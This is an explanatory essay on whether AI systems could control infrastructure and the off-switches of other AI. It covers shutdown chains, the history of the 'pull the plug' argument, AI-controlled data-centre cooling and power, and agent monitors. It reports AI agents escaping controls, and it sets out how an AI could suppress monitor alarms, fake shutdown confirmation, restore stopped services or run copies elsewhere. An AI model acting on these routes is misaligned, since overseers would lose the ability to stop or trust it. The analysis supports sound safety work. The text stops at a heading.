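# Could AI systems control other systems, including the off-switches of AI?

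## What does switching an AI off involve, and what does the "pull the plug" argument say?

An off-switch for an AI system is any mechanism that can stop it from running, such as a button on a web page, a command to a server, a block on a network connection or the breaker for a whole building. People who hear that advanced AI could become dangerous often answer that someone would pull the plug if it did. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* reports that officials at Britain's foreign ministry raised this as one of their key questions when they invited a visitor to discuss AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump giving a similar answer, "We'll have a little gear. Boom".

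People who make the "pull the plug" argument assume that humans run the power supply, the monitoring and the switch. AI systems already do part of the monitoring, and they could take on more of these jobs. The off-switch's value as a safeguard depends on which systems AI controls, including whether it controls the off-switches of other AI systems.

### What "off" means for a model

A trained AI model is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, and it does nothing by itself. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, converts the user's request into numbers, and uses both to calculate a reply, one fragment of text at a time. This doesn't change the file, so the same weights can run in many places at once, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run them.

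A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, needs far more chips than a phone contains. It runs in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with heavy-duty power and cooling. The developer may own the building or rent the machines from another firm, which is called cloud hosting. A phone app does little more than send the user's messages to a model running elsewhere and display the replies. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, points out that turning off the phone therefore does not shut the model down. The model continues to answer other users. Some small models do run on the phone itself, and switching the phone off stops that copy of the model.

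Closing the app achieves even less when the system is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts rather than only answering questions. An agent works in a loop in which the model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. The loop often runs on a server, where it can continue for hours after the user has shut the laptop. An agent may also have started other tasks, such as a scheduled payment or a job on another machine, and these can continue after the agent has stopped.

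"Switching it off" can thus mean at least four things.

| Action | What stops | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping one session | One conversation, or one agent's task | The model, still serving all its other users |
| Withdrawing a model from service | All use through the developer's own service | The weights in storage, and any copies that others hold |
| Deleting the weights | Any future run from that copy | Every other copy, backups included |
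| Cutting a building's power | Everything on the machines inside, including other customers' work | The weights on disk, and the same model in other buildings |

An operator can reverse the first two quickly. Deletion is permanent, but only for the copies that somebody finds, and when a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody knows where all the copies are. Cutting the power is the crudest of the four, but it doesn't erase the weights, so an operator can load them again when the power returns.

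A shutdown can also be partial. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) sorts such mechanisms by the level at which they act, from chips and buildings through networks to software. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections among many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site. The owner at each level has technical control of the switch, and need not be the company that built the model. Broader actions disrupt more unrelated work.

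AI does not yet have the single off-switch that most people picture. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He contrasts AI with a factory, where one big switch stops every machine, and says that such a switch for AI is still more "an aspiration than a reality".

### The shutdown chain

Every kind of stop requires five steps, which together make up the shutdown chain. Somebody or something must notice that the system is misbehaving, decide to stop it, give the order, carry the order out, and confirm that the system has stopped.

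Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints and issue refunds, and the agent starts refunding orders that no customer has sent back. A fraud-detection program detects that refunds have passed their usual hourly number and alerts the manager on call. She looks at a dozen of the refunds, decides that the agent must stop, and presses "suspend" on a control page. Software at the cloud host then ends the running process and cancels the key that let the agent into the payments account. The control page now shows the agent as stopped, but the manager hasn't confirmed it until she opens the bank record twenty minutes later and finds no new refunds.

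A person performs three of the steps here and software performs the other two. The manager's steps also depend on software, since she bases her decision on what the fraud program flagged, and if she is tired she will accept the result shown on the control page without checking it. All of this software could be AI, though none of it has to be.

OpenAI already uses an AI monitor for the first step in a shutdown, detecting a problem. A monitor is a program that watches another AI and raises an alarm or stops it. Axios reports that OpenAI's monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI set this up after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems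 at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The company says the current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Its stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", in which people would no longer decide on or order the shutdown either.

A government that wanted to order a shutdown would have to work through the same chain from outside. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, it would need to find out where the incident originates, what the least disruptive mechanism for halting it is, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify the result.

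### The argument and its first statements

The blog Conscious Entities has the everyday form of the argument, from a colleague of its author who used to say that computers would never be dangerous because if they "got cheeky, you could just pull the plug out". Spelled out, the reasoning needs five premises:

1. We would notice in time that the system had become dangerous.
2. We would agree to stop it.
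3. We could reach the switch.
4. The switch would work.
5. We could bear the loss of whatever the system had been doing for us.

If all five premises hold, a dangerous AI is a problem with a known and fairly easy remedy. But the argument depends on all five. If, for illustration, each premise were 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be only about 59 per cent. The argument also works only if "we" means people.

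The idea of pulling the plug is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing raised it on 15 May 1951 in a talk on the BBC's Third Programme. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) puts the usual audience for a Third Programme broadcast at around 90,000. In the talk, *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), he said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought the species ought to "feel greatly humbled".

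Turing granted that the off-switch would work only for the sake of argument, while making a point about human pride. In another talk of the same period, he expected that machines would at some stage take control. Elsewhere in the broadcast, he gave a reason to doubt the off-switch. An earlier speaker in the series, the physicist Douglas Hartree, had assured listeners that a computer only carries out its instructions blindly. Turing replied that people who give a machine its orders may not know what the consequences will be. If so, switching it off at a strategic moment requires somebody to watch the machine and recognise that moment when it comes.

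Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up that difficulty nine years later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. Wiener (1960) set out to refute the belief, which he attributed to ordinary people, that because people make machines, a machine's operation is "at any time open to human interference".

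Wiener objected that, within a limited range, machines act much faster than people, who may come to understand what a machine was doing only long after it has finished. Human control works by feedback, in which a person acts, sees the result and corrects. Being able to change the machine's course is therefore not enough, because the operator may lack the information that would prompt the change. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles and motor nerves may be perfectly sound but the patient cannot stand because they can no longer sense the body's position. With a machine that handles its data faster than people can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

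One of his examples is a driver who hits the wall before he can react. A slower example fits the present question better. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have reached the switch on any day of those six months, and it would have worked. The first premise therefore failed even though the third and fourth held throughout.

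Wiener's evidence was modest. The most impressive machines he could cite were draughts programs that learned to beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel, the American computer scientist who wrote the best known of them, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie", that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's rules. Samuel may have been right about the machines of 1960, but the bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified, because he finds out late. Wiener concluded that people who start a process too fast and too final to interrupt should be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

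### When an AI performs one of the steps

Wiener's machines were fast, but they did not operate the gauges that their owners read. Once an AI performs a step of the shutdown chain, the premise that depends on that step is about how the AI will behave rather than about people. The premise may still turn out to be true, but people can no longer make it true by their own efforts.

If people rely on an AI monitor to notice trouble, the first premise holds only when the monitor detects the trouble and reports it. Anthropic has published figures for the monitoring it described in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since superseded. Its testers ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks ten times each. According to Axios, the monitor never caught half of them, caught 8 every time, and caught about a dozen on some runs but not others. The monitor was not deliberately concealing the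 attacks it missed. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a harder case, in which a system smarter than its overseers hides its plans until it has a copy running somewhere else. Monitoring scores for today's models cannot establish how likely that is.

If an AI decides when to switch a system off, the second premise is false, since nobody has to agree to anything. That is not obviously worse, because people are bad at making this decision. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that the incentives to use an off-switch are "just not aligned" even where building one would be trivial, because stopping a system loses its owner money and competitive position. If Anyone Builds It similarly says that AI companies which saw models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident. An automatic rule isn't subject to these commercial incentives,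 but it can stop the wrong system, or fail to stop the right one, with nobody able to overrule it in time.

Ordering a shutdown bears on the third premise because the order travels through accounts, control pages and networks. If an AI manages those, people can reach the switch only through the AI. Even without that complication, the premise holds better in some cases than others. Vermeer told Hall that a cut-off is "probably technically trivial" where the defenders know which machines are involved, since it amounts to unplugging a cable, but that doing the same worldwide is almost impossible. The law can also prevent a shutdown. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut the power to an escaped AI both quickly and lawfully.

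The fourth premise depends on two steps, carrying out the shutdown order and confirming that the AI has stopped. An AI that operates the power controls or the cloud host's scheduling software can fail to carry out the order. An AI that reports the result can show a shutdown that never happened. The second failure is worse because the people in charge will stop checking. Ordinary equipment can cause the same confusion, for instance when backup generators keep a data centre running after it loses its grid connection.

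The fifth premise matches no step in the chain. An AI that has no part in its own shutdown could still defeat the argument here by doing work that people cannot do without. The blog Conscious Entities asks what happens if the computer with the plug is running air traffic control, and whether anyone could then land the planes with pencil and paper. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns businesses of a milder version, in which a shutdown disrupts everyday operations around the world, and urges them to have a plan. The blog reasonably suggests keeping simpler backup systems and making sure that people can take the key tools away from the central AI and work them by hand. Somebody has to pay for those backups, set them up and practise with them before an emergency.

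## Which systems does AI already control, and does that include its own power and cooling?

AI already controls the cooling in some of the buildings it runs in, and AI-guided software reduces the power AI chips use when the grid is short of electricity. In both cases, people set the limits and can take back control. In many other places, AI only gives advice.

How much control an AI has over a machine depends on what, if anything, a person must do before the machine acts. Some AI systems recommend an action, and a person decides whether to carry it out. Others prepare an action that goes ahead once a person approves it. A smaller number act alone, within limits.

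### Advice to a human operator

Grid control rooms use AI mostly for advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes programs that improve forecasts and give operators recommendations during critical moments. The operators still make the decisions. Automatic control of the grid is much older than AI. Protective relays have long disconnected faulty lines in a fraction of a second without anyone's approval, but they follow fixed rules that engineers can check in advance.

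Google's first AI system for cooling data centres also gave advice. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and they slow down or switch off if it builds up. Large sites remove the heat with pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, explain that people find this equipment hard to run efficiently because the machines affect one another in complicated ways, the weather changes, and settings that suit one building may not suit the next.

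Google's engineers trained a group of neural networks to predict the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. The training data were past readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, power use, pump speeds and setpoints (the values equipment is set to maintain). Two further groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could rule out recommendations that would take the building past its operating limits.

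In a live data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. They cut PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, by 15 per cent, so a PUE of 1.20 would drop to 1.17. On a typical test day, the ratio fell sharply when the engineers turned the recommendations on and jumped back when they turned them off.

### Action after a person approves

AlphaEvolve is a Google agent that uses the company's Gemini models to write algorithms. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the agent found a new scheduling rule for Borg, the software that decides which jobs run on which machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025 and recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. The recovered capacity comes from machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, but whose processors can still take on work.

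AlphaEvolve wrote the scheduling rule, people put it into service, and Borg applies it when placing jobs. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve the Google AI that writes its own code*, the rule is simple code that engineers can read and debug. Their approval is therefore a meaningful check, because an engineer can work out what a short rule will do before deploying it, which nobody can do by reading the millions of numbers in a neural network. The 0.7 per cent measures only the saving, and the rule can affect every job that passes through it. Other companies can now use the same method on their own systems, because Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a product manager there.

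Agents that run cloud servers can work with or without human approval. Cloud companies let customers create, enlarge, restart and delete servers by sending commands, and an agent with a key to the account can send the same commands as a human administrator. The account's owner decides what the key permits. With a read-only key, the agent can diagnose a fault and suggest a repair. With a broader key, it can make the repair itself, either immediately or after someone approves it. Switching between these arrangements may take only a change of settings. Approval is also a weaker safeguard when an engineer has many requests to review and the previous ones were all fine.

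### Cooling without approval

Google let its AI control data centre cooling without operators' approval because the AI's recommendations were too much work to follow. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators had learned useful things from the recommendations, such as spreading the load across more equipment, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

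In the system that followed, a program in Google's cloud collects readings on the cooling plant from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program selects the combination that should use the least energy while meeting safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre. A local control system there checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

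Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Several act before anything in the building changes:

- The program estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- It checks the remaining actions against limits that the operators wrote, and the local control system then checks them again.
- Google also confined the program to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allows, which gave up some of the possible savings.

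The other mechanisms handle failures. Google continuously monitors the AI for violations of the safety constraints and keeps the cloud program in constant communication with the plant. If the AI violates a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid jolting the equipment. Operators' commands override the AI's, and operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the building to the fixed rules of conventional automation.

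This off-switch has several advantages. People can reach it, a second system enforces the limits, and the data centre loses only some efficiency when they use it. The five-minute interval between snapshots also helps, although a cooling fault could still develop in that time. Few other jobs that people might give to AI have such a good substitute for it.

When autonomous control began, the plant used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than it had in the past. Nine months later it used about 30 per cent less, as the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was surprised to see the system save energy by using winter conditions to produce colder water than normal. This was harmless and within the operators' limits, but it shows that people who set a system's limits cannot always foresee what it will do within them.

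Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar algorithm on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes their program used 50 measurements to choose 12 settings, some of which turned equipment on or off. It considered 100,000 permitted combinations, discarded those likely to break a limit on future readings, and chose among the rest based on predicted energy use and the uncertainty of those predictions. Limits on the readings were harder to guarantee than limits on the settings, because the program had to predict the readings.

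The researchers could guarantee limits on the program's actions, such as the lowest setpoint it might choose, but not on the results, such as the water temperature an hour later, because those depended on the program's predictions being right. They sometimes had to make manual adjustments. The building's management system could also change an action before passing it to the equipment.

The trials cut energy use by about 9 and 13 per cent at the two sites. The team alternated daily between the AI and the conventional controller to compare them fairly, which also tested whether the buildings could run without the AI. Most operators would have to schedule such a test separately.

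### What runs in data centres now

Google's autonomous cooling system is well known, but evidence of how widely Google uses it is limited. Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that it was running in "multiple" data centres. Uptime Institute (2025), a data-centre advisory body, describes Google's AI in the present tense as adjusting chillers and pumps every five minutes, and asks who stays in charge. Data Centre Magazine (2026) goes further and reports that Google has deployed the neural networks across its data centres worldwide since 2016.

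The magazine's account is not reliable enough to settle the question. It misreports the 15 per cent cut in PUE overhead as a 15 per cent improvement in PUE itself, which would lower the PUE of the building in the earlier example from 1.20 to 1.02. In July 2016, Evans and Gao wrote that they had tested the system on a live data centre and were still planning a wider release. The safer reading is that Google has used autonomous cooling at several sites since 2018 and probably still does.

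Writers also disagree about which technique Google uses to cool its data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, because the controller might use predictive control instead. But Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind and Google, say their own reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to the one that cools Google's data centres. The choice of technique matters little for the off-switch, because either kind of program can change the settings without a person's approval.

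Companies other than Google now use AI to control cooling. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes controls at the data-centre company Equinix that use reinforcement learning to make small, continuous changes to airflow, with guardrails to keep the changes within safe limits. *AI cooling optimization* (Uptime Institute, 2026) reports that such systems are becoming more common, but warns that the savings operators advertise are not always comparable and may not carry over to other buildings. Google's own two figures, for example, are not comparable, because the 40 per cent refers to cooling energy in a test of the advisory system, while the 30 per cent refers to the energy needed per unit of cooling under autonomous control.

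These cooling programs are specialised networks that predict temperatures and energy use, not chatbots or general-purpose agents. Nobody has reported a large language model controlling the chillers of the building it runs in. AI as a category therefore controls its own cooling, and Google's cloud-based controller does so in a loose sense, but this isn't true of the models people usually have in mind when they worry about shutting AI down.

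### Software that turns down the chips

Unlike cooling systems, software from Emerald AI, an American start-up, directly changes how AI jobs run. The company wants data centres to use less electricity when the grid is under strain, so that utilities can connect new sites sooner. Its program, Emerald Conductor, can cut consumption by limiting the power each chip draws, pausing a job, or giving a job fewer chips.

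Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues tested Conductor on a cluster of 256 NVIDIA chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona (*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, 2025). The local utilities asked for the cluster to cut its power use to 25 per cent below its average for three hours, with a gradual 15-minute change at each end. Conductor met the target on 1 May 2025, during one utility's peak demand, and again on 3 May, during the other's.

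People first sorted the AI jobs by how much slowdown each could tolerate. The strictest category allowed none, while the others allowed average speed to fall by up to 10, 25 or 50 per cent over three to six hours. When a peak approached, a simulator predicted how each mix of measures would affect power use and speed. Conductor then sent commands to the servers, and training jobs saved their progress before pausing. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, the software achieved every required power reduction and kept every job within its permitted slowdown.

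Conductor is only partly AI. Its simulator learned from measurements, but people devised the strategies for choosing among jobs. One strategy slows the most flexible jobs first, and another spreads the delay more evenly. Still, the software starts and stops AI jobs without human approval for each one. This makes it the closest example here of AI-guided software operating a working off-switch for AI, though its purpose is to save power and every paused job is supposed to start again.

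*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, with less predictable demands, held in London in December 2025. It ran a cluster of 96 newer NVIDIA chips for five days. EPRI, an electricity research institute that took part, reports that the cluster received 22 live requests from the grid, including emergency signals with no warning. One reproduced the sudden loss of generation that followed a lightning strike in 2019. The cluster cut its power by about 30 per cent within 40 seconds, and in other tests by 40 per cent in about a minute. A control-room procedure that waits for a person to review each job could not respond that quickly.

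In Phoenix the software had left live services untouched, because users notice delayed replies. Williams and colleagues included live services by moving 10 per cent of a Virginia cluster's live traffic to another cluster in Illinois during a winter peak in Virginia. Power use fell in Virginia, but the model went on answering from Illinois. Power use in one building can therefore drop by a large amount while the AI service as a whole carries on as before.

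SiliconANGLE's *Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (2026) reports that Emerald's software has since been deployed commercially at a data centre in California, which adjusted its entire load during a period of peak demand. The utility in Santa Clara now offers faster and larger connections to data centres that commit to adjusting their load in this way. A site in Manassas, Virginia, is due to open before the end of 2026 with nearly 100 megawatts, about 770 times the power of the London cluster.

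*Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) describes a coalition to promote data centres that respond to the grid by shifting computing work, discharging batteries or using their own generators. Such a data centre has considerable control over its own power. The grid operator usually makes the request, but software inside the data centre determines how to meet it.

### Agents that manage other agents

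Agents can also start and stop one another. In a typical arrangement, a lead agent divides a task into parts and starts a subagent for each, with its own instructions and tools. The lead agent reads what the subagents send back, gives them more to do, and shuts down those that have finished or got stuck. Commercial programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code already work this way. The person who set the task may never see the instructions passed between the agents.

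A lead agent usually stops a subagent for ordinary reasons, such as when the work is finished. It has authority only over the agents in its own task, and it cannot withdraw a model from service or delete the weights. The user can normally end the whole session, and the account's owner can cap spending and withdraw permissions. But if a subagent starts behaving badly, the lead agent may be the only one in a position to notice, and it may run on the same model as the subagent.

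### What grid bodies and security agencies permit

Existing grid rules leave the use of AI largely open. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory cybersecurity standards for the continent's main power network. A commentator on Energy Central pointed out in February 2026 that almost all of these standards predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it. He added that power companies must still consider the new risks AI could pose to systems that monitor or control the grid.

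NERC has paid more attention to data centres as consumers of power. *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that NERC has seen large customers cut or swing their demand within seconds, which leaves grid operators little or no time to respond. A 30 per cent drop in demand over 40 seconds helps the grid if operators asked for it, but is otherwise a hazard. NERC's guideline of May 2026 is voluntary. According to Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, it recommends closer communication, monitoring and possible controls on rapid changes, and NERC plans to submit binding standards to the federal energy regulator by the end of 2026.

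Security agencies took a firmer position on AI itself in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies include building management systems in this definition, so it covers a data centre's cooling plant as well as dams and power stations.

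CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions, meaning decisions about preventing physical harm to people, property and the environment. They consider such models too unreliable for this because a model can produce a plausible but false reading or give an operator false information. They do not apply the same near-ban to every use of AI. They describe small predictive models in local controllers that help to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state, and they place language models mainly in business offices, working on data exported from the plant.

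For other decisions, the agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. They want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and they want the operator, not the supplier, to control whether AI features are on. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills needed to run the equipment by hand.

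Google's cooling system follows much of this advice by using independent checks and returning to fixed rules. It does not meet a strict human-in-the-loop standard, because people supervise the system without approving each action. The agencies accept such a design if the operator adds safeguards and points where people can intervene, but their guidance is voluntary. Independent industrial safety systems are a stronger safeguard because they can stop equipment whatever the main controller does.

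### Which steps of a shutdown AI performs today

AI and AI-guided software now play some part in most steps of the shutdown chain, usually for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI.

| Step | What AI or AI-guided software does | What people or ordinary software do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Flags unusual readings in equipment and suspicious behaviour by agents | People investigate the alarm |
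| Deciding | Selects AI jobs to slow or pause; ends subagents | People decide whether a model is too dangerous to run |
| Ordering | Sends commands to pause jobs or limit chip power | People order a model's withdrawal or a site's closure |
| Carrying out | Adjusts cooling equipment, within limits | Ordinary software ends processes and limits power; people can disconnect equipment |
| Confirming | Estimates how much power a cluster is using | Meters measure the power; people check that the system has stopped |

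AI has advanced furthest in noticing, where its mistakes are also easiest to overlook. It is less advanced in confirming that an action has happened, but it played a part in that step in the London trial. Conductor, the software that ordered the power reduction, used a predictive model to estimate the cluster's total power from readings on the chips. The data-centre company supplied separate meter readings to train and check that model. Without the separate meters, the only evidence of the reduction would have come from Conductor itself.

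People still decide whether an AI has become dangerous enough to shut down. OpenAI's monitor alerts staff, who judge the alarm, although the company intends to automate the response in severe cases. Google's cooling system automatically switches to a simpler controller when the AI breaks a limit, but people set that limit beforehand. The published accounts of these deployments do not describe AI operating a data centre's main breaker. Conductor can reduce AI's power use, and Google's system can change how the building is cooled, but people can still cut the power to both.

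## Why would AI control of infrastructure weaken the power to switch AI off?

People can still reach the breakers in the buildings where AI runs, but switching them off protects people only if they know when to act, their order gets through, they can bear losing the AI's work, and the AI isn't also running somewhere else. AI control of other systems can undermine all of these conditions. An AI may supply the information people use to decide, run the systems that carry their order, or do essential work. Copies of it may also run in places that the people giving the order do not control. Any one of these can be enough to defeat a shutdown.

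### When switching off is worth the cost

Suppose operators suspect that an AI will cause a disaster. Call the probability that they are right p, and the harm the AI would then do H. Leaving the AI on costs pH on average. Switching it off costs C whether or not the suspicion was correct, because everybody who relied on the AI loses its services either way. The attempt also prevents the harm only with probability e, so an average harm of p(1 − e)H remains. Switching off is the better choice when

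C + p(1 − e)H < pH, which simplifies to p > C/(eH).

The right-hand side is how likely the danger must be for a shutdown to be worthwhile. For a hypothetical harm of $100 billion, this threshold depends on C and e as follows.

| | Shutdown works 95% of the time | Shutdown works 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown costs $1 billion | About 1% | 2% |
| Shutdown costs $20 billion | About 21% | 40% |

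If shutdown causes little loss and works reliably, a 1 in 90 chance of disaster is reason enough to stop the AI, but if it causes a large loss and often fails, sensible people would leave the AI running even at a 1 in 3 chance. Most of that difference comes from the loss, C, because raising C from 1 to 20 multiplies the threshold for shutdown by twenty, while cutting e from 95 to 50 per cent slightly less than doubles it. If C is larger than eH, the threshold passes 100 per cent, and shutdown is expected to cause more loss than it prevents even when disaster is otherwise certain.

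The formula adds up everyone's losses, but the company that controls the switch may count only its own. If it would bear the full $1 billion cost of a shutdown but only a tenth of the $100 billion harm, its threshold for shutting down is about 11 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for society. The formula also treats the decision as a single choice, but operators can often pause a system for an hour, which costs less and gives them time to investigate.

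### When an AI supplies the evidence

Operators seldom observe an AI's behaviour directly. They look at alarms, summaries and dashboards, and whatever produces these shapes their estimate of p.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 similar AI systems are dangerous, and an operator should switch off any system with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. An independent monitor raises an alarm for 90 per cent of the dangerous systems and, wrongly, for 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises no alarm for 5 dangerous systems and 855 harmless ones. A system that triggers no alarm therefore has a 5 in 860 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.6 per cent, and the operator can reasonably leave it on. But if the system also runs the monitor and can suppress its alarms, the absence of an alarm is not evidence of safety. The chance of danger is still 5 per cent, so the operator should switch the system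 off, even though the monitor shows the same thing as before.

People can be misled even if the AI hides nothing on purpose. They might believe a monitor catches nine in ten attacks when it misses half, as Anthropic's monitor did in the company's published tests.

The American military's use of Anthropic's Claude models shows how an AI can matter to a decision without carrying it out. Scientific American describes Claude turning large amounts of unstructured data into readable intelligence reports. An expert quoted in the article stresses that Claude was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. That limit is important, but people who could fire weapons were still reading Claude's summaries.

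This route weakens the off-switch less when the operator has other sources of information to check. An operator can check a data centre's temperature or power use with a separate meter. It is harder to check whether a model has begun to plan something across millions of conversations, because no team of people could read them all. The operator would have to use samples or a second AI, and would need some reason to trust the second AI more than the first.

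### When the order passes through systems an AI runs

If an AI runs the login systems, control pages or scheduling software that a shutdown order passes through, the shutdown depends on how the AI handles the order.

Automatic repair can undo a shutdown. Software that keeps online services available checks whether the required number of copies is running, and starts a new one when a copy stops. To keep a service off, someone must set the required number to zero rather than just end the process. An AI that manages the service could treat the shutdown as a fault and restore the number, as part of the job its owner gave it.

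AI security software could also block a legitimate shutdown. An administrator who logs in at three in the morning and starts deleting servers looks very much like an intruder, so an AI that guards the account might well lock her out. Locking out someone who behaves this way would usually be right. Legitimate emergency shutdowns are rare, so the AI would have few examples of them to learn from.

The case for this route rests more on how such systems work than on incidents. The route is the easiest of the four to block, at least in principle. If people keep a path to the switch that avoids the AI, as Google's operators do with its cooling system, and test that path from time to time, AI control of the ordinary path matters much less.

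### When other work depends on the AI

Dependence raises C. It arises when people have organised their work around a system and would lose something if it went away, even if the AI isn't hostile and the equipment works. The Pentagon's effort to stop using Claude in 2026 is the best-documented example.

Anthropic and the US government had fallen out over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. PBS reported that in late February President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months to remove technology already built into military platforms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Fortune (2026) that Pentagon leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how much they depended on one software provider with no alternative.

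In March, Air Force Times (2026) published a Reuters report on what removing Claude involved. Palantir had built parts of its Maven intelligence and targeting platform with Anthropic's programming agent and would have to rebuild them. The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Staff were searching large datasets by hand in Excel, a task Claude had previously done. Some were deliberately slow to comply, and a chief information officer at one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the dispute would end before the deadline. The military was still using Claude in its operations against Iran, according to Reuters' sources.

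Six months after the formal designation, Michael said about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models. He called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the BBC had learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The whole process took a little over seven months.

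That figure overstates how long an emergency stop would take. Nobody at the Pentagon thought Claude was about to cause a disaster, the order itself allowed six months, and a frightened commander could have cut the connection much sooner and accepted the disruption. But the case does show people protecting an AI from removal for their own reasons: they liked the tool, had work in progress, and expected their superiors to change their minds. The Pentagon also did not become less dependent on AI, because it replaced Claude with models from other companies.

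People may also depend on an AI emotionally. Those who regard it as a friend, or who worry about its welfare, could oppose a shutdown even if it would cost them no money.

### When the AI can run in other places

Engineers run copies of important services in several buildings so that a fault in one does not interrupt the service. This also makes the service harder to stop on purpose. In the winter trial of grid-responsive computing in Virginia, for example, the model kept answering from Illinois while power use in Virginia fell.

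When cooperative companies run copies of an AI system, switching it off becomes somewhat harder but not impossible. Each extra operator has to be contacted and may be slow to act. If twenty operators each had a 95 per cent chance of complying in time, independently of one another, the chance that all would comply would be only about 36 per cent. In practice, though, one developer can often withdraw its model everywhere at once, because it controls access to all the copies.

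Nobody has that control over a model whose weights are public, or over a stolen copy. An AI that copied itself to computers outside its developer's reach would present the same problem, and nobody might know where to find it. A large model can run only where there are enough chips, but smaller models can run in far more places.

Stopping a model may also achieve little if another model can do the same harm. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* makes this point about attackers, who can turn to open-source or foreign models when an American company withdraws its own. In that case e, the chance that switching the model off prevents the harm, is low even if the switch works.

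### A longer list of obstacles

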